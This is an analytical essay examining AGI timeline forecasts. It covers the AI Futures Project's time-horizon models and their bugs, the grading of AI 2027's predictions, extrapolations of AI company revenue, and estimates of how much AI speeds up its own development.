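titotal also noticed that the starting horizon has no effect on when the curve becomes infinite. That date depends only on the first doubling time and the percentage reduction, so it would be the same if today's horizon were 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. Lifland replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. By this rule, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would be 36 doublings further back, and its first doubling would take about 16 years.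 That deals with the absurd case. It still leaves the date resting on the first doubling time and the percentage reduction, and only the doubling time has measurements behind it.

To check the model against the past, titotal ran it backwards. The model implied that AI research was much slower in 2022 than in 2025 because researchers had less help from AI, but Jurkovic had estimated that the AI tools of 2022–2024 sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. The superexponential curve also fitted METR's older measurements poorly.

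Lifland traced most of this to a bug. As AI advanced, its speedup of research was supposed to rise from 1.1x to 8.5x, with the gain above 1 growing by a steady percentage. The speedup would then have been 1.87x at the halfway point. The code instead applied the steady percentage to the whole speedup and got 3.06x, so AI helped with research much too early. Fixing the bug moved the median nine months later.

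With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve fits past data well. Lifland admitted that this was partly luck, since nobody had tested the fit before publication. The exponential version now fits the oldest data worse, which he had expected because its doubling time was shorter than the historical average. He also gives less weight to models older than GPT-3.5, because METR measured them on a different set of very short tasks. That may be sensible, but it leaves even fewer points to determine the curve's shape.

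*AI 2027* also included a graph with a rising curve that hadn't come from the model, and the group later found a separate bug in the code that drew it. Kokotajlo and the blogger Scott Alexander, another of the scenario's authors, had shared versions of the graph when new METR results seemed to support it. Lifland apologised, but pointed out that the model's typical run rose more slowly during 2025 than the curve in the graph, so the new results would have looked even better against a correct one. He also acknowledged that the results were mostly evidence of a short doubling time and provided little evidence about whether growth was superexponential.

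In the other method, the forecasters fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates they had adjusted by judgement. Lifland agreed that this part of the model had little point and left it out of the next version.

titotal more generally thought that METR's 11 data points couldn't support so complicated a model, and that people shouldn't base life decisions on it. Lifland replied that if he left a factor out, he would have to adjust for it by intuition anyway. People also can't avoid relying on some view of AGI timelines, for example when they decide whether to spend years at law school. This is a good reason to write the guesses down and let others criticise them, but it doesn't make the resulting dates more reliable than the guesses.

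Fixing the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, along with a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Model simulates a leading AI company from 2012 onwards. It uses the company's computing power and number of researchers to calculate how much research the company can do with the AI available at the time. More research produces better algorithms, though each improvement is harder to find than the last. Better algorithms raise effective compute, which makes AI better at coding and research, and this speeds up further improvements.

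The first stage ends with an Automated Coder. The model uses METR's time-horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute this requires. Each doubling of the horizon needs less additional effective compute than the one before, but progress slows if companies can't get enough chips or staff.

The next stage depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. Once AI writes all the code, the company's main constraint is computing power for experiments, and better taste lets it learn more from each one. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the company's best human researcher.

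In the last stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends largely on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's median inputs it doesn't, and if better taste were the only source of progress, each doubling of the research speedup would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, however, successive doublings get faster. The model gave a 26% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year and 43% within three years, so even an accurate forecast of when the Automated Coder arrives would leave the date of AGI quite uncertain.

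The main inputs again combine measurements and guesses:

| Input | Value or assumption | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Past time horizons | METR's series | Measured |
| Present doubling time | About 5.5 months | Judgement, from measured trends of 4 and 7 months |
| Reduction in the effective compute needed per doubling | 8% | Guess |
| Horizon required for an Automated Coder | 3 years for Kokotajlo | Guess |
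| Growth in computing power and staff | Slower than in the April model | Projection |
| How fast AI's taste improves | Similar to AI's past progress on other skills | Inferred from data on those skills |

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its model's inputs have empirical support and that the rest are intuitive guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the model and offers an alternative with eight. Its main objection is to the superexponential input, which alone can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

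### How modelling choices moved the date

With median inputs and superexponential growth, the April model dated the superhuman coder to January 2027. This is earlier than Lifland's August 2027 median because that figure also took in runs with slower curves. The new model, also with his median inputs, gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the five years as follows:

| Change | Approximate delay |
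|---|---|
| Revised inputs, mostly about the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Including the computation that experiments require | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of the delay came from 80% horizons growing more slowly than the forecasters expected. Almost all the rest came from changes to the model and to its authors' expectations. A reader who saw the date move five years could therefore easily have overestimated how disappointing AI progress had been.

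The two years in the table have two causes. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, algorithms would improve twice as fast for ever, even though improvements become harder to find. The model also overestimated how much AI would help before it became a superhuman coder. About half of that overestimate came from the bug described above and half from an assumption that the group later thought was too generous.

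The date still depended heavily on the shape of the curve. Kokotajlo compared three versions with his other inputs unchanged:

| Growth of the time horizon | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Superexponential | 2029 |
| Exponential, with his usual doubling time | 2034 |
| Exponential, doubling about every 4 months | 2030 |

An exponential trend at the recent, faster pace thus gives almost the same date as his superexponential one. But Kokotajlo doubted that he should have kept the same required horizon. On an exponential curve, even an AI that beat people at every task would have a finite horizon, so the horizon can't simply mean the task length beyond which a company would do better to hire a person. A forecaster who uses an exponential curve has to define the horizon differently, and perhaps change the required horizon too.

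In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one, because of his impression of Claude Opus 4.6, and shortened the first doubling time from 5.5 months to four. On a superexponential curve where the horizon starts at four hours and each doubling takes 8% less time than the last, the shorter first doubling brings the date forward by about 11 months with the old three-year threshold. Lowering the threshold then brings it forward by about three more months, half as much as if every doubling took four months. The measured trend in doubling times therefore probably affected his new date more than his impression of the model did. The group has since made coding uplift its main anchor and revised its dates again.

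### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* made many specific predictions about 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) reports that the quantities forecast were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace overall.

In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At a constant 65% of that pace, it would arrive in about March 2028, almost four years earlier than the December 2031 date from the new model, which the group had released only weeks before. The two dates can differ so much because slowing the whole scenario evenly keeps its later acceleration, including the large speedup from AI's help with research. The new model had reduced that speedup.

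Progress on uplift scored 17%. One of the graders explained in a comment on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, that the score was so low mostly because the AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. The group wrote *AI 2027* before METR published its study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. It later decided that uplift had only reached its original early-2025 estimate by the end of that year.

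Suppose forecasters think AI makes engineers 20% faster and expect this uplift to rise to 40%. They later learn that it was really 5% at the start and has risen to 22%. Uplift has grown by 17 percentage points, nearly the 20 they expected. But measured from their original 20%, it has grown by only two points, so the prediction scores 10%. A low score like this reflects the error in the starting estimate more than the pace of progress. The revised estimate may also be wrong, because uplift is so hard to measure.

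Company revenue and valuation together scored 80%. Revenue was already ahead of the scenario, and the same grader later wrote that it was further ahead and that valuation was by then about on track. The overall score therefore depends on which quantities the graders include and how they weight them. The graders were also assessing their own forecast. Falling behind the scenario is consistent with what they believed when they wrote it, since Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030.

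Grading can show whether AI is improving at about the expected speed, but it is much less useful for distinguishing between curves that start out almost the same. Both columns below start from 15 minutes in March 2025 with a first doubling time of 4.5 months, and leave out any help from AI with research.

| Date | 80% horizon, exponential | 80% horizon, each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
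| March 2027 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| March 2028 | 64 hours | 5 work-years |

METR's figure of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 was above both curves, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. The figure suggests that 4.5 months was too long a doubling time, but after only one year the curves were too close together to tell which shape fits better. By March 2027 the curves will differ nearly fourfold, which METR may be able to detect if it has enough long tasks. The speedups that *AI 2027* predicts once AI has automated coding can't be tested until then.

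## Extrapolating AI revenue

AI companies' revenue has grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted, and some forecasters extrapolate it until it reaches a level they think only AGI could earn. An AI that could do almost any job would be worth a large share of the world's wages, so the companies selling it could earn trillions of dollars a year.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project extrapolated AI revenue from $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually, to $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy. Revenue would have to grow 5,000-fold, which would take six years at that rate, until around the end of 2031.

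### Five versions

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, got much earlier dates from Anthropic's revenue alone, which had grown tenfold a year for three years and reached about $10 billion at the end of 2025. Larsen expected AGI to arrive when the leading AI company was earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year. He defined AGI as the point at which losing the AIs would slow AI research more than losing the people would. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would pass $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028.

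He chose the upper figure because a company earning a tenth of world output would have rivals, and together they might make up half the economy or more, which seemed impossible without AGI. He chose the lower figure mainly because he thought AGI was unlikely during 2026. The early end of his range therefore comes mainly from an opinion about the date that the calculation was supposed to estimate.

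*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) uses wages to estimate the revenue of an AI industry that can do all remote work. About 60% of US GDP goes to workers, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The US is about a quarter of the world economy, so Erdil scales this up to $30 trillion worldwide, then lowers it to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. He then extrapolates the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia, which he chose because it publishes quarterly accounts and sells to big technology companies as well as AI developers. If Nvidia's revenue keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it reaches $20 trillion in seven to eight years.

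Ryan Greenblatt answered with a version for the US economy. He assumed that AI companies would earn about $20 billion in 2025, half of it in the US, and that their revenue would keep tripling every year. He guessed that each dollar of revenue might correspond to ten dollars of extra output, because customers keep most of the benefit. AI would then account for a fifth of US GDP, or about $6 trillion, once AI companies earned $600 billion a year in the US. If each dollar of revenue corresponds to only three to five dollars of output, AI would reach that share about a year later. Greenblatt didn't particularly like the method, and he gave about a 35% chance that revenue would keep growing at least this fast until AI reached that share.

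*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI in August 2026, has the most recent calculation. It finds that frontier AI revenue would reach the size of today's world economy in about six years if it kept tripling. The paper calls this "very naive" and doesn't offer it as a forecast, but uses it to argue that either growth slows within six years or AI will have reshaped the whole economy.

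| Version | Starting revenue | Yearly growth | Threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $20 billion | 4.1x | $100 trillion | End of 2031 |
| Larsen | $10 billion (Anthropic) | 10x | $100 billion to $10 trillion | End of 2026 to end of 2028 |
| Erdil | Nvidia's in early 2025 | About 2x | $20 trillion | 2032–33 |
| Greenblatt | $10 billion (US only) | 3x | $600 billion | Early to mid-2029 |
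| You and Bye | $105 billion (Anthropic and OpenAI) | 3x | About $100 trillion | 2032 |

Much of the spread in dates comes from the assumed growth rates. If the AI Futures Project used Larsen's tenfold growth, its date would move from the end of 2031 to autumn 2029. With 4.1-fold growth, Larsen's range would run from summer 2027 to late 2030.

Anthropic's growth is a poor guide to the industry's because some of it came from catching up with OpenAI and overtaking it. For this reason, You and Bye add the two companies' revenues together. The combined run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and grew from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

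### What the companies earn now

Until October 2026, forecasters had to rely on leaks and on what the companies chose to announce for revenue figures. Anthropic then filed for a stock-market listing, publishing its prospectus on 26 October and adding third-quarter results on 2 November. A US prospectus must include audited annual accounts, though its quarterly figures are usually unaudited. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, so recent figures for its revenue come from press reports, mostly with unnamed sources.

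| Figure | Amount | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2023–2025 combined | $5.0 billion | Annual accounts in the prospectus |
| Anthropic's revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | Quarterly accounts in the prospectus |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | Quarterly accounts in the prospectus |
| Anthropic's run rate, 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | Company's own measure, in the prospectus |
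| OpenAI's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | One unnamed source |
| OpenAI's run rate, late September 2026 | Nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI's run rate, end of November 2026 | About $50 billion | Press report |

Reports of OpenAI's revenue conflict. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 29 September that its annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives $50 billion, unchanged from two months earlier, which was about when Mills's report appeared.

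The quarterly figure, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes to a person familiar with the matter, helps to decide between them. Revenue of $10 billion in a quarter is an average run rate of $40 billion a year. If revenue was growing by 50% a quarter, the run rate at the end of September would have been about 22% higher, or $49 billion. The $70 billion figure is therefore either wrong or counts something else.

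Anthropic's growth has slowed too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expected growth to pick up in the fourth. The run rate rose by $10 billion, or 14%, in October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). But that works out to about 48% a quarter, almost the same pace as in the third quarter.

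Together the two companies were at about $131 billion at the end of October, 25% above Epoch's total from about three months earlier. That is equivalent to 2.4-fold growth a year, compared with an annualised 7.5-fold between January and August. The individual figures are rough, but the slowdown is large. Even so, Anthropic's 47% a quarter amounts to 4.7-fold growth a year, faster than every version in the first table except Larsen's.

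Larsen's trend has also held so far in 2026. At October's pace, Anthropic's run rate would pass $100 billion in December, roughly tenfold growth for the year. But most of that growth came before August, and the current pace is far too slow to reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

### Run rates and double counting

A growing company's run rate is higher than its revenue over the past year. In late 2025, OpenAI expected revenue of a little over $13 billion for the calendar year and a run rate of about $20 billion at the end of it, according to Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026*. If revenue grows steadily at tenfold a year, the run rate at the end of the year is about 2.6 times that year's revenue. If revenue triples each year, the ratio is 1.6. In either case, a forecaster who confuses run rate with annual revenue gets a date that is off by about five months.

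Companies also count sales differently. When customers buy access to a model through a cloud platform, OpenAI books only its own share, while Anthropic books the full price, so adding their revenues mixes two measures. Adding up the whole industry's revenue can also count the same money more than once. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* gives an example in which customers spend $100 on an AI app. The app keeps $40 and pays $60 to the company that made the model, which keeps $30 and pays $30 to the hosting company. Adding the three companies' sales of $100, $60 and $30 gives $190 of apparent AI revenue.

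These problems matter less than they might seem to. If revenue triples every year, overstating it by a factor of 1.9 moves the forecast date by seven months. The error is serious only if the overstatement grows over time, because it then also distorts the growth rate.

### How much growth may slow

Every version in the first table assumes that revenue keeps growing by the same percentage each year, which few companies have managed for long. Erdil gives the example of internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. Anyone who extended that trend in 2000 would have expected revenue of $100 trillion in 2007. After inflation, revenue has doubled at most twice since 2000.

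Data from the investor ICONIQ show a similar pattern in individual software companies. Once a fast-growing company earns more than $50 million a year, its growth rate tends to fall by a third to a half each time its revenue doubles. Josh You of Epoch AI cited these data in a discussion of Schubert's *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026). The table below applies this slowdown to Anthropic, starting from $81 billion at the end of October and the present doubling time of about 5.4 months. If the growth rate falls by a third, the next doubling takes 50% longer.

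| Growth rate | $1 trillion a year | $10 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Mid-2028 | Late 2029 |
| Falls by a third with each doubling | Late 2029 | About 2040 |
| Falls by half with each doubling | About 2032 | About 2080 |

Erdil found that Nvidia's revenue had grown in a straight line since early 2023, with annualised revenue rising by about $20 billion every quarter. At that pace, it would take 250 years to reach $20 trillion. He thought this was clearly too pessimistic and preferred a curve on which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling of revenue, rather than by half as it does on a straight line. His median estimate for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, and he gave it a 30% chance of happening within ten. Nvidia's revenue has since risen above that line, continuing to double about once a year.

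AI companies' revenue growth has so far slowed much less than ICONIQ's pattern would predict. Combined growth at Anthropic and OpenAI sped up in 2025 and again in early 2026, when both already had billions in revenue. You and Bye suggest the speedup may have been a burst. OpenAI's revenue was about $28 million in 2022, grew more than tenfold in 2023 after the launch of ChatGPT, and then slowed to threefold growth in 2024. Coding agents may have set off another burst in late 2025, when they became good enough to work on their own. A forecaster who measures growth during a burst will get a date that is too early, unless AI becomes useful for new kinds of work, such as large projects or general office jobs, soon enough to start another burst.

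Extrapolating revenue also requires knowing whether it grows because models improve or because more people adopt them, since adoption eventually runs out of new customers. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500 already pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year each, so the number of Fortune 500 companies paying that much can't double.

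But most of Anthropic's recent growth seems to have come from existing customers. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over the same year. The retention figure doesn't show whether customers are spending more because better models can do more of their work or because they started with a few programmers and have since given the tools to everyone.

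### Tying revenue to capability

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a version of its model that relates revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead of the calendar. Until then, the leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. With the frontier at 161 points, this gives

future revenue = present revenue × 10^((ECI − 161) ÷ 15).

At the index's recent pace of 15 points a year, this also means revenue grows tenfold a year. As with effective compute, the advantage is that forecasters can assume a different pace. If the index rose only 7.5 points a year, revenue would grow 3.2-fold a year. The group then guesses how much the leading company will earn when it first has an Automated Coder, and the model described in the previous section calculates the date.

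The forecasters didn't use the tenfold figure because they expected revenue growth to slow soon. They assumed five- to sevenfold growth a year instead. Anthropic's growth has since slowed to slightly below that range, so their judgement was more accurate than the fitted trend, at least for the third quarter. But this means that the main input of this version also depends on judgement.

The link between the index and revenue is also loose over short periods. If the index rises steadily by 15 points a year, the original relationship predicts revenue growth of 78% a quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in one quarter and 47% in the next, without any comparable swing in the index.

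The AI Futures Project acknowledges that revenue also depends on a company's profit margin and on how much computation it uses to serve customers. Even if these stayed constant, revenue might not rise exponentially with the index. The formula also leaves out delays in adoption. Under it, revenue would stop growing as soon as the index stopped rising, whereas You and Bye expect revenue to keep growing for some time as more people start using existing models. Forecasters who fit such a formula to past data attribute all the growth from adoption to better models.

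The revenue version gave about the same date for Automated Coder as the versions that used time horizons and coding uplift. Kokotajlo found this somewhat reassuring, since he had guessed the inputs without working out the results. But the same few people guessed the inputs to all three versions, and the group concedes it may have unconsciously favoured values that fitted its existing views.

### Computing capacity and margins

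To earn more from AI, a company needs more chips or more revenue per chip. One objection to Larsen's argument was that Anthropic's computing capacity would only roughly triple each year, so to grow revenue tenfold in a year, it would have to earn about 3.3 times as much per unit of computation, and about 11 times as much to do so two years in a row. Erdil had found in 2025 that AI revenue per chip hadn't risen since ChatGPT came out, even though the models had improved enormously, and he expected it to stay flat or fall.

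Anthropic soon showed that revenue per dollar of computing could rise. In the first half of 2026 it earned about $1.80 for every dollar it spent on computing, up from around 50 cents a year earlier. Its spending on computing grew almost fourfold, to nearly $9 billion, while its revenue grew 14-fold. The ratio fell in the third quarter, when Anthropic had to buy expensive computing capacity on short contracts. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts also cost it about $600 million in revenue. Its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%.

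Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Only $70.7 billion of this is due in the year to September 2027. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, Anthropic would earn about $280 billion in that year, or nearly $4 for each dollar of these payments. That ratio is about twice what it managed in the first half of 2026, and competitors are cutting prices. Anthropic could reach that revenue by buying still more capacity at short notice, but computing bought this way has just reduced its margins.

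A company can also raise revenue without improving its models by moving chips from research to serving customers. OpenAI spent about $16.3 billion on computing in 2025 and Anthropic about $6.8 billion, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). Both spent more than they expected to earn that year, and part of the spending went to research and development. A company can move chips this way only until it runs out of research chips, and its next models would suffer.

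### What else could earn as much

Larsen's lower threshold of $100 billion is hard to connect with AGI, since Walmart's yearly revenue is about $700 billion and Toyota's is about $330 billion. One reply is that Walmart mostly captures spending that would have happened anyway, whereas an AI company has to create something new to grow so quickly. This makes AI revenue more informative about AGI than Walmart's revenue, but it doesn't show that $100 billion is the right threshold.

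The upper threshold of $10 trillion is more convincing, because a company would have to sell AI to almost every industry to earn that much, and any important skill the AI lacked would limit its sales. Still, AI that was excellent at engineering, medicine and law but couldn't do manual work or come up with research ideas might earn that much if companies had long enough to adopt it. A defender of Larsen's argument accepted that AI not much better than today's might reach $10 trillion after another decade. He restricted the argument to the next few years, when companies wouldn't have time to rebuild every industry around such limited AI. The right threshold therefore depends on the date, since revenue of $10 trillion would be strong evidence of AGI in 2029 but much weaker evidence in 2036.

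Erdil's $20 trillion may also be too high because it's what people now earn for remote work, and competing AI companies would probably charge much less. If they charged a tenth as much, AI could do all remote work while earning $2 trillion. At one doubling a year, that would bring his date forward by more than three years.

AGI could also arrive before it earns much revenue. A company might use it for its own research first, or limit who can buy it. Anthropic already sells its Claude Mythos 5.2 model only to vetted organisations. A forecaster who treats high revenue as the sign of AGI would then date its arrival too late.

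### Revenue as evidence

People who favour the method argue that revenue is harder to game than a benchmark. A company can train its models on questions like those in a test, but customers won't keep paying for a model that doesn't help them. Lifland replied that forecasters still have to choose whose revenue to extrapolate and how its growth will change, and that start-ups' growth usually slows a lot. He thought the time horizon was about as good in this respect.

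In May 2026 Schubert argued on the Effective Altruism Forum for using revenue trends to forecast AGI. He said that they require less theory than comparisons with the brain and are more direct than benchmarks. He concluded that cautious people who distrust speculation should no longer assume that AGI is far off. Hype might explain high share prices and investment, but he found it less plausible that people who use AI every day are mistaken about its value. He thought that anyone who expects very long timelines now has to explain why revenue growth would slow dramatically.

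Schubert's distinction between investment and use weakens the case for extrapolating Nvidia's revenue, because that revenue measures what companies spend on building AI. The distinction is also less reassuring about OpenAI's revenue than about Anthropic's. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Research probably accounts for much of the loss, but customers might buy less if they had to cover the full cost. Anthropic's operating loss was only $567 million on $17 billion of revenue.

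Yarrow Bouchard replied to Schubert that the revenue so far is also consistent with a bubble, or with narrow AI that is useful but won't lead to AGI. Bouchard called extending a trend without knowing its cause "mysticism", and gave the example of a driver who presses the accelerator, extrapolates, and expects to pass the speed of light. Bouchard also pointed out that investors don't buy a share just because its price has risen for three years.

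The comparison with shares is weak because a share price already reflects what investors expect, so its past rise is a poor guide to its future. Revenue usually changes more gradually, and a company that has just grown by 47% in a quarter is likely to grow in the next one. There is also a causal reason to expect growth, since better AI brings in revenue that pays for more computing, which helps to produce better AI. Bouchard is right, though, that this loop can weaken at any point, and that a revenue chart can't be used to predict when. To judge that, a forecaster has to return to the arguments about what AI will be able to do.

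Larsen's critics made a similar point about his reasoning. If only AGI could earn $10 trillion, then anyone who doubts that AGI will arrive by 2028 should also doubt that revenue will reach $10 trillion by then, so the revenue trend can't prove to them that AGI is coming. One critic gave the example of a puppy that had doubled in size in a few weeks, and would soon be far larger than any normal dog if it kept growing at that rate.

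Revenue data can still change a forecaster's mind gradually. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI is on its way to automating most of the economy, and an 80% chance that it's an ordinary new industry. They think revenue has a 60% chance of tripling next year in the first case and a 20% chance in the second. If revenue triples, their probability of the first case should rise from 20% to 43%. If it doesn't, that probability should fall to 11%. The size of the change depends on how unlikely they thought a tripling was for an ordinary industry, and few industries have grown this fast at this size.

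Josh You took roughly this position in the forum discussion. He found Anthropic's growth strongly suggestive, though not proof, that transformative AI was imminent. He also thought it showed that language models would be a bigger advance than the smartphone, barring a catastrophe or a global ban. He considered it a fairly safe forecast that Anthropic would still be more than doubling its revenue every year when it was as big as the largest technology companies. At its present growth rate, Anthropic's revenue would reach $700 billion a year in spring 2028.

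## Extrapolating how much AI speeds up its own development

AI companies use their own models to build the next ones. If better models make that work faster, the next models arrive sooner, so some forecasters extrapolate the trend in this speedup instead of revenue. The AI Futures Project gave this method the most weight in its August 2026 forecasts. In November, the group moved its forecast dates earlier, and the biggest reason was a new estimate of the speedup at Anthropic.

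### Faster coding, faster research and faster progress

A claim that AI has made a company "twice as fast" can mean that its engineers write code twice as fast, that its researchers get twice as much done overall, or that its models improve twice as fast. These speedups can differ because coding is only part of a researcher's job, and because models also improve when companies train them with more computation, which faster researchers don't provide.

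A rough calculation shows how much a speedup in coding can shrink before it reaches overall AI progress. Suppose coding is half of a researcher's work and AI makes it 20 times as fast. Suppose too that doubling researchers' output makes algorithms improve only about 1.4 times as fast, because researchers still have to wait for computers to run their experiments, and that better algorithms account for half of overall progress.

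| Quantity | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Coding | 20x |
| A researcher's whole output | 1.9x |
| Improvement of algorithms | 1.4x |
| Overall progress | 1.2x |

A real company would probably do better than this, since AI also helps with work other than coding and researchers can switch to projects that need a lot of code. But under the same assumptions, AI would have to let researchers get nearly six times as much done to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues warned in November that making progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger change than making staff 1.7 times as productive.

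### The August 2026 model

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast Automated Coder by assuming that coding uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. A simple case shows why this is plausible. Suppose AI does a share *f* of the coding instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. Then

uplift = 1 ÷ (1 − *f*)

and uplift − 1 = *f* ÷ (1 − *f*).

If *f* follows a logistic curve that levels off at 100%, this ratio grows exponentially. AI does half of the coding at an uplift of 2x and 95% of it at 20x, the value Kokotajlo chose for Automated Coder.

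A curve that levels off at exactly 100% would always leave a few tasks that people do better. The group thought this unrealistic, so its full model sets the curve's upper limit above 100%. As a result, uplift grows a little faster than exponentially as AI gets close to Automated Coder.

With Kokotajlo's values the simple version gives May 2028. The other rows below apply the same formula to different inputs, starting from mid-August 2026.

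| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift at Automated Coder | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | Spring 2029 |
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | September 2028 |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | May 2027 |

Raising the threshold from 20x to 32x delays the forecast date by only four months. The estimate of the present speedup matters more, especially when it is low. Changing it from 1.04x to 1.2x moves the date by a year, because the gain is five times as large (20% rather than 4%). Few experiments could reliably distinguish those two values.

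The final forecasts for Automated Coder had medians of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Lifland's 90th percentile was in 2070. He again set his date later than the model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes, and because he thought a shortage of training data might slow progress.

### Developer studies and staff surveys

METR has run two controlled studies of how much AI speeds up programmers. For the first, 16 experienced developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects that they had worked on for years. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

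Most developers in METR's first study had used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are now very old, so in August 2025 METR began a second study with ten of the same developers and 47 new ones, paid $50 an hour. METR (2026) found it harder to recruit developers and keep them in the study as coding agents became popular. It thought its estimated speedup of 1.04x to 1.2x was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Someone who relies on an agent may not want to do half of their tasks without it.

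The second study's result was also out of date by the time the AI Futures Project used it. If the result describes developers at the end of 2025 and their gain doubles every five months, their speedup would have reached between 1.1x and 1.6x by August 2026. Anthropic's engineers also have better models than the public and know how to use them well, so Kokotajlo's choice of a higher starting value seems reasonable, although no experiment supports 2x in particular.

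Surveys of Anthropic's staff give much higher numbers. The AI Futures Project used a survey from September 2025, in which the median uplift was 1.25x, and one from April 2026, in which the geometric mean was 4x. The gain, meaning the uplift minus 1, therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, or doubled about every two months. The group lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the April survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above Anthropic's usual trend in capability.

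People may exaggerate how much AI helps them, as METR's first study suggests. If they always overstate the gain by the same proportion, the starting value is wrong but the doubling time isn't, so surveys could still show the trend. But the two surveys were hardly comparable. Anthropic had picked the people in the September survey from its 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, and the group compared a median with a geometric mean, which is usually higher when a few people give very large numbers. *wunan's shortform* quotes a critic who suspected that the figures in another Anthropic survey were inflated. Power users in that survey reported a median of 2x and a mean of more than 3x.

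METR (2026) found that the staff survey Anthropic used in its February risk report provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the wording of the questions may have influenced the answers.

Reported productivity gains have kept rising. In informal Slack polls in October, employees using Anthropic's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If coding uplift had gone from 4x in April to 12x in October, it would be on track to reach Kokotajlo's threshold for Automated Coder in about January 2027. But the October figure covers people's whole jobs, not just coding, and METR considered the polls very weak evidence, according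 to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Employees had put little effort into their answers, and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to avoid self-reports by estimating the speedup from the amount of code produced. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) put this figure into several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. As a simple illustration, if research output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code gives twice as much research.

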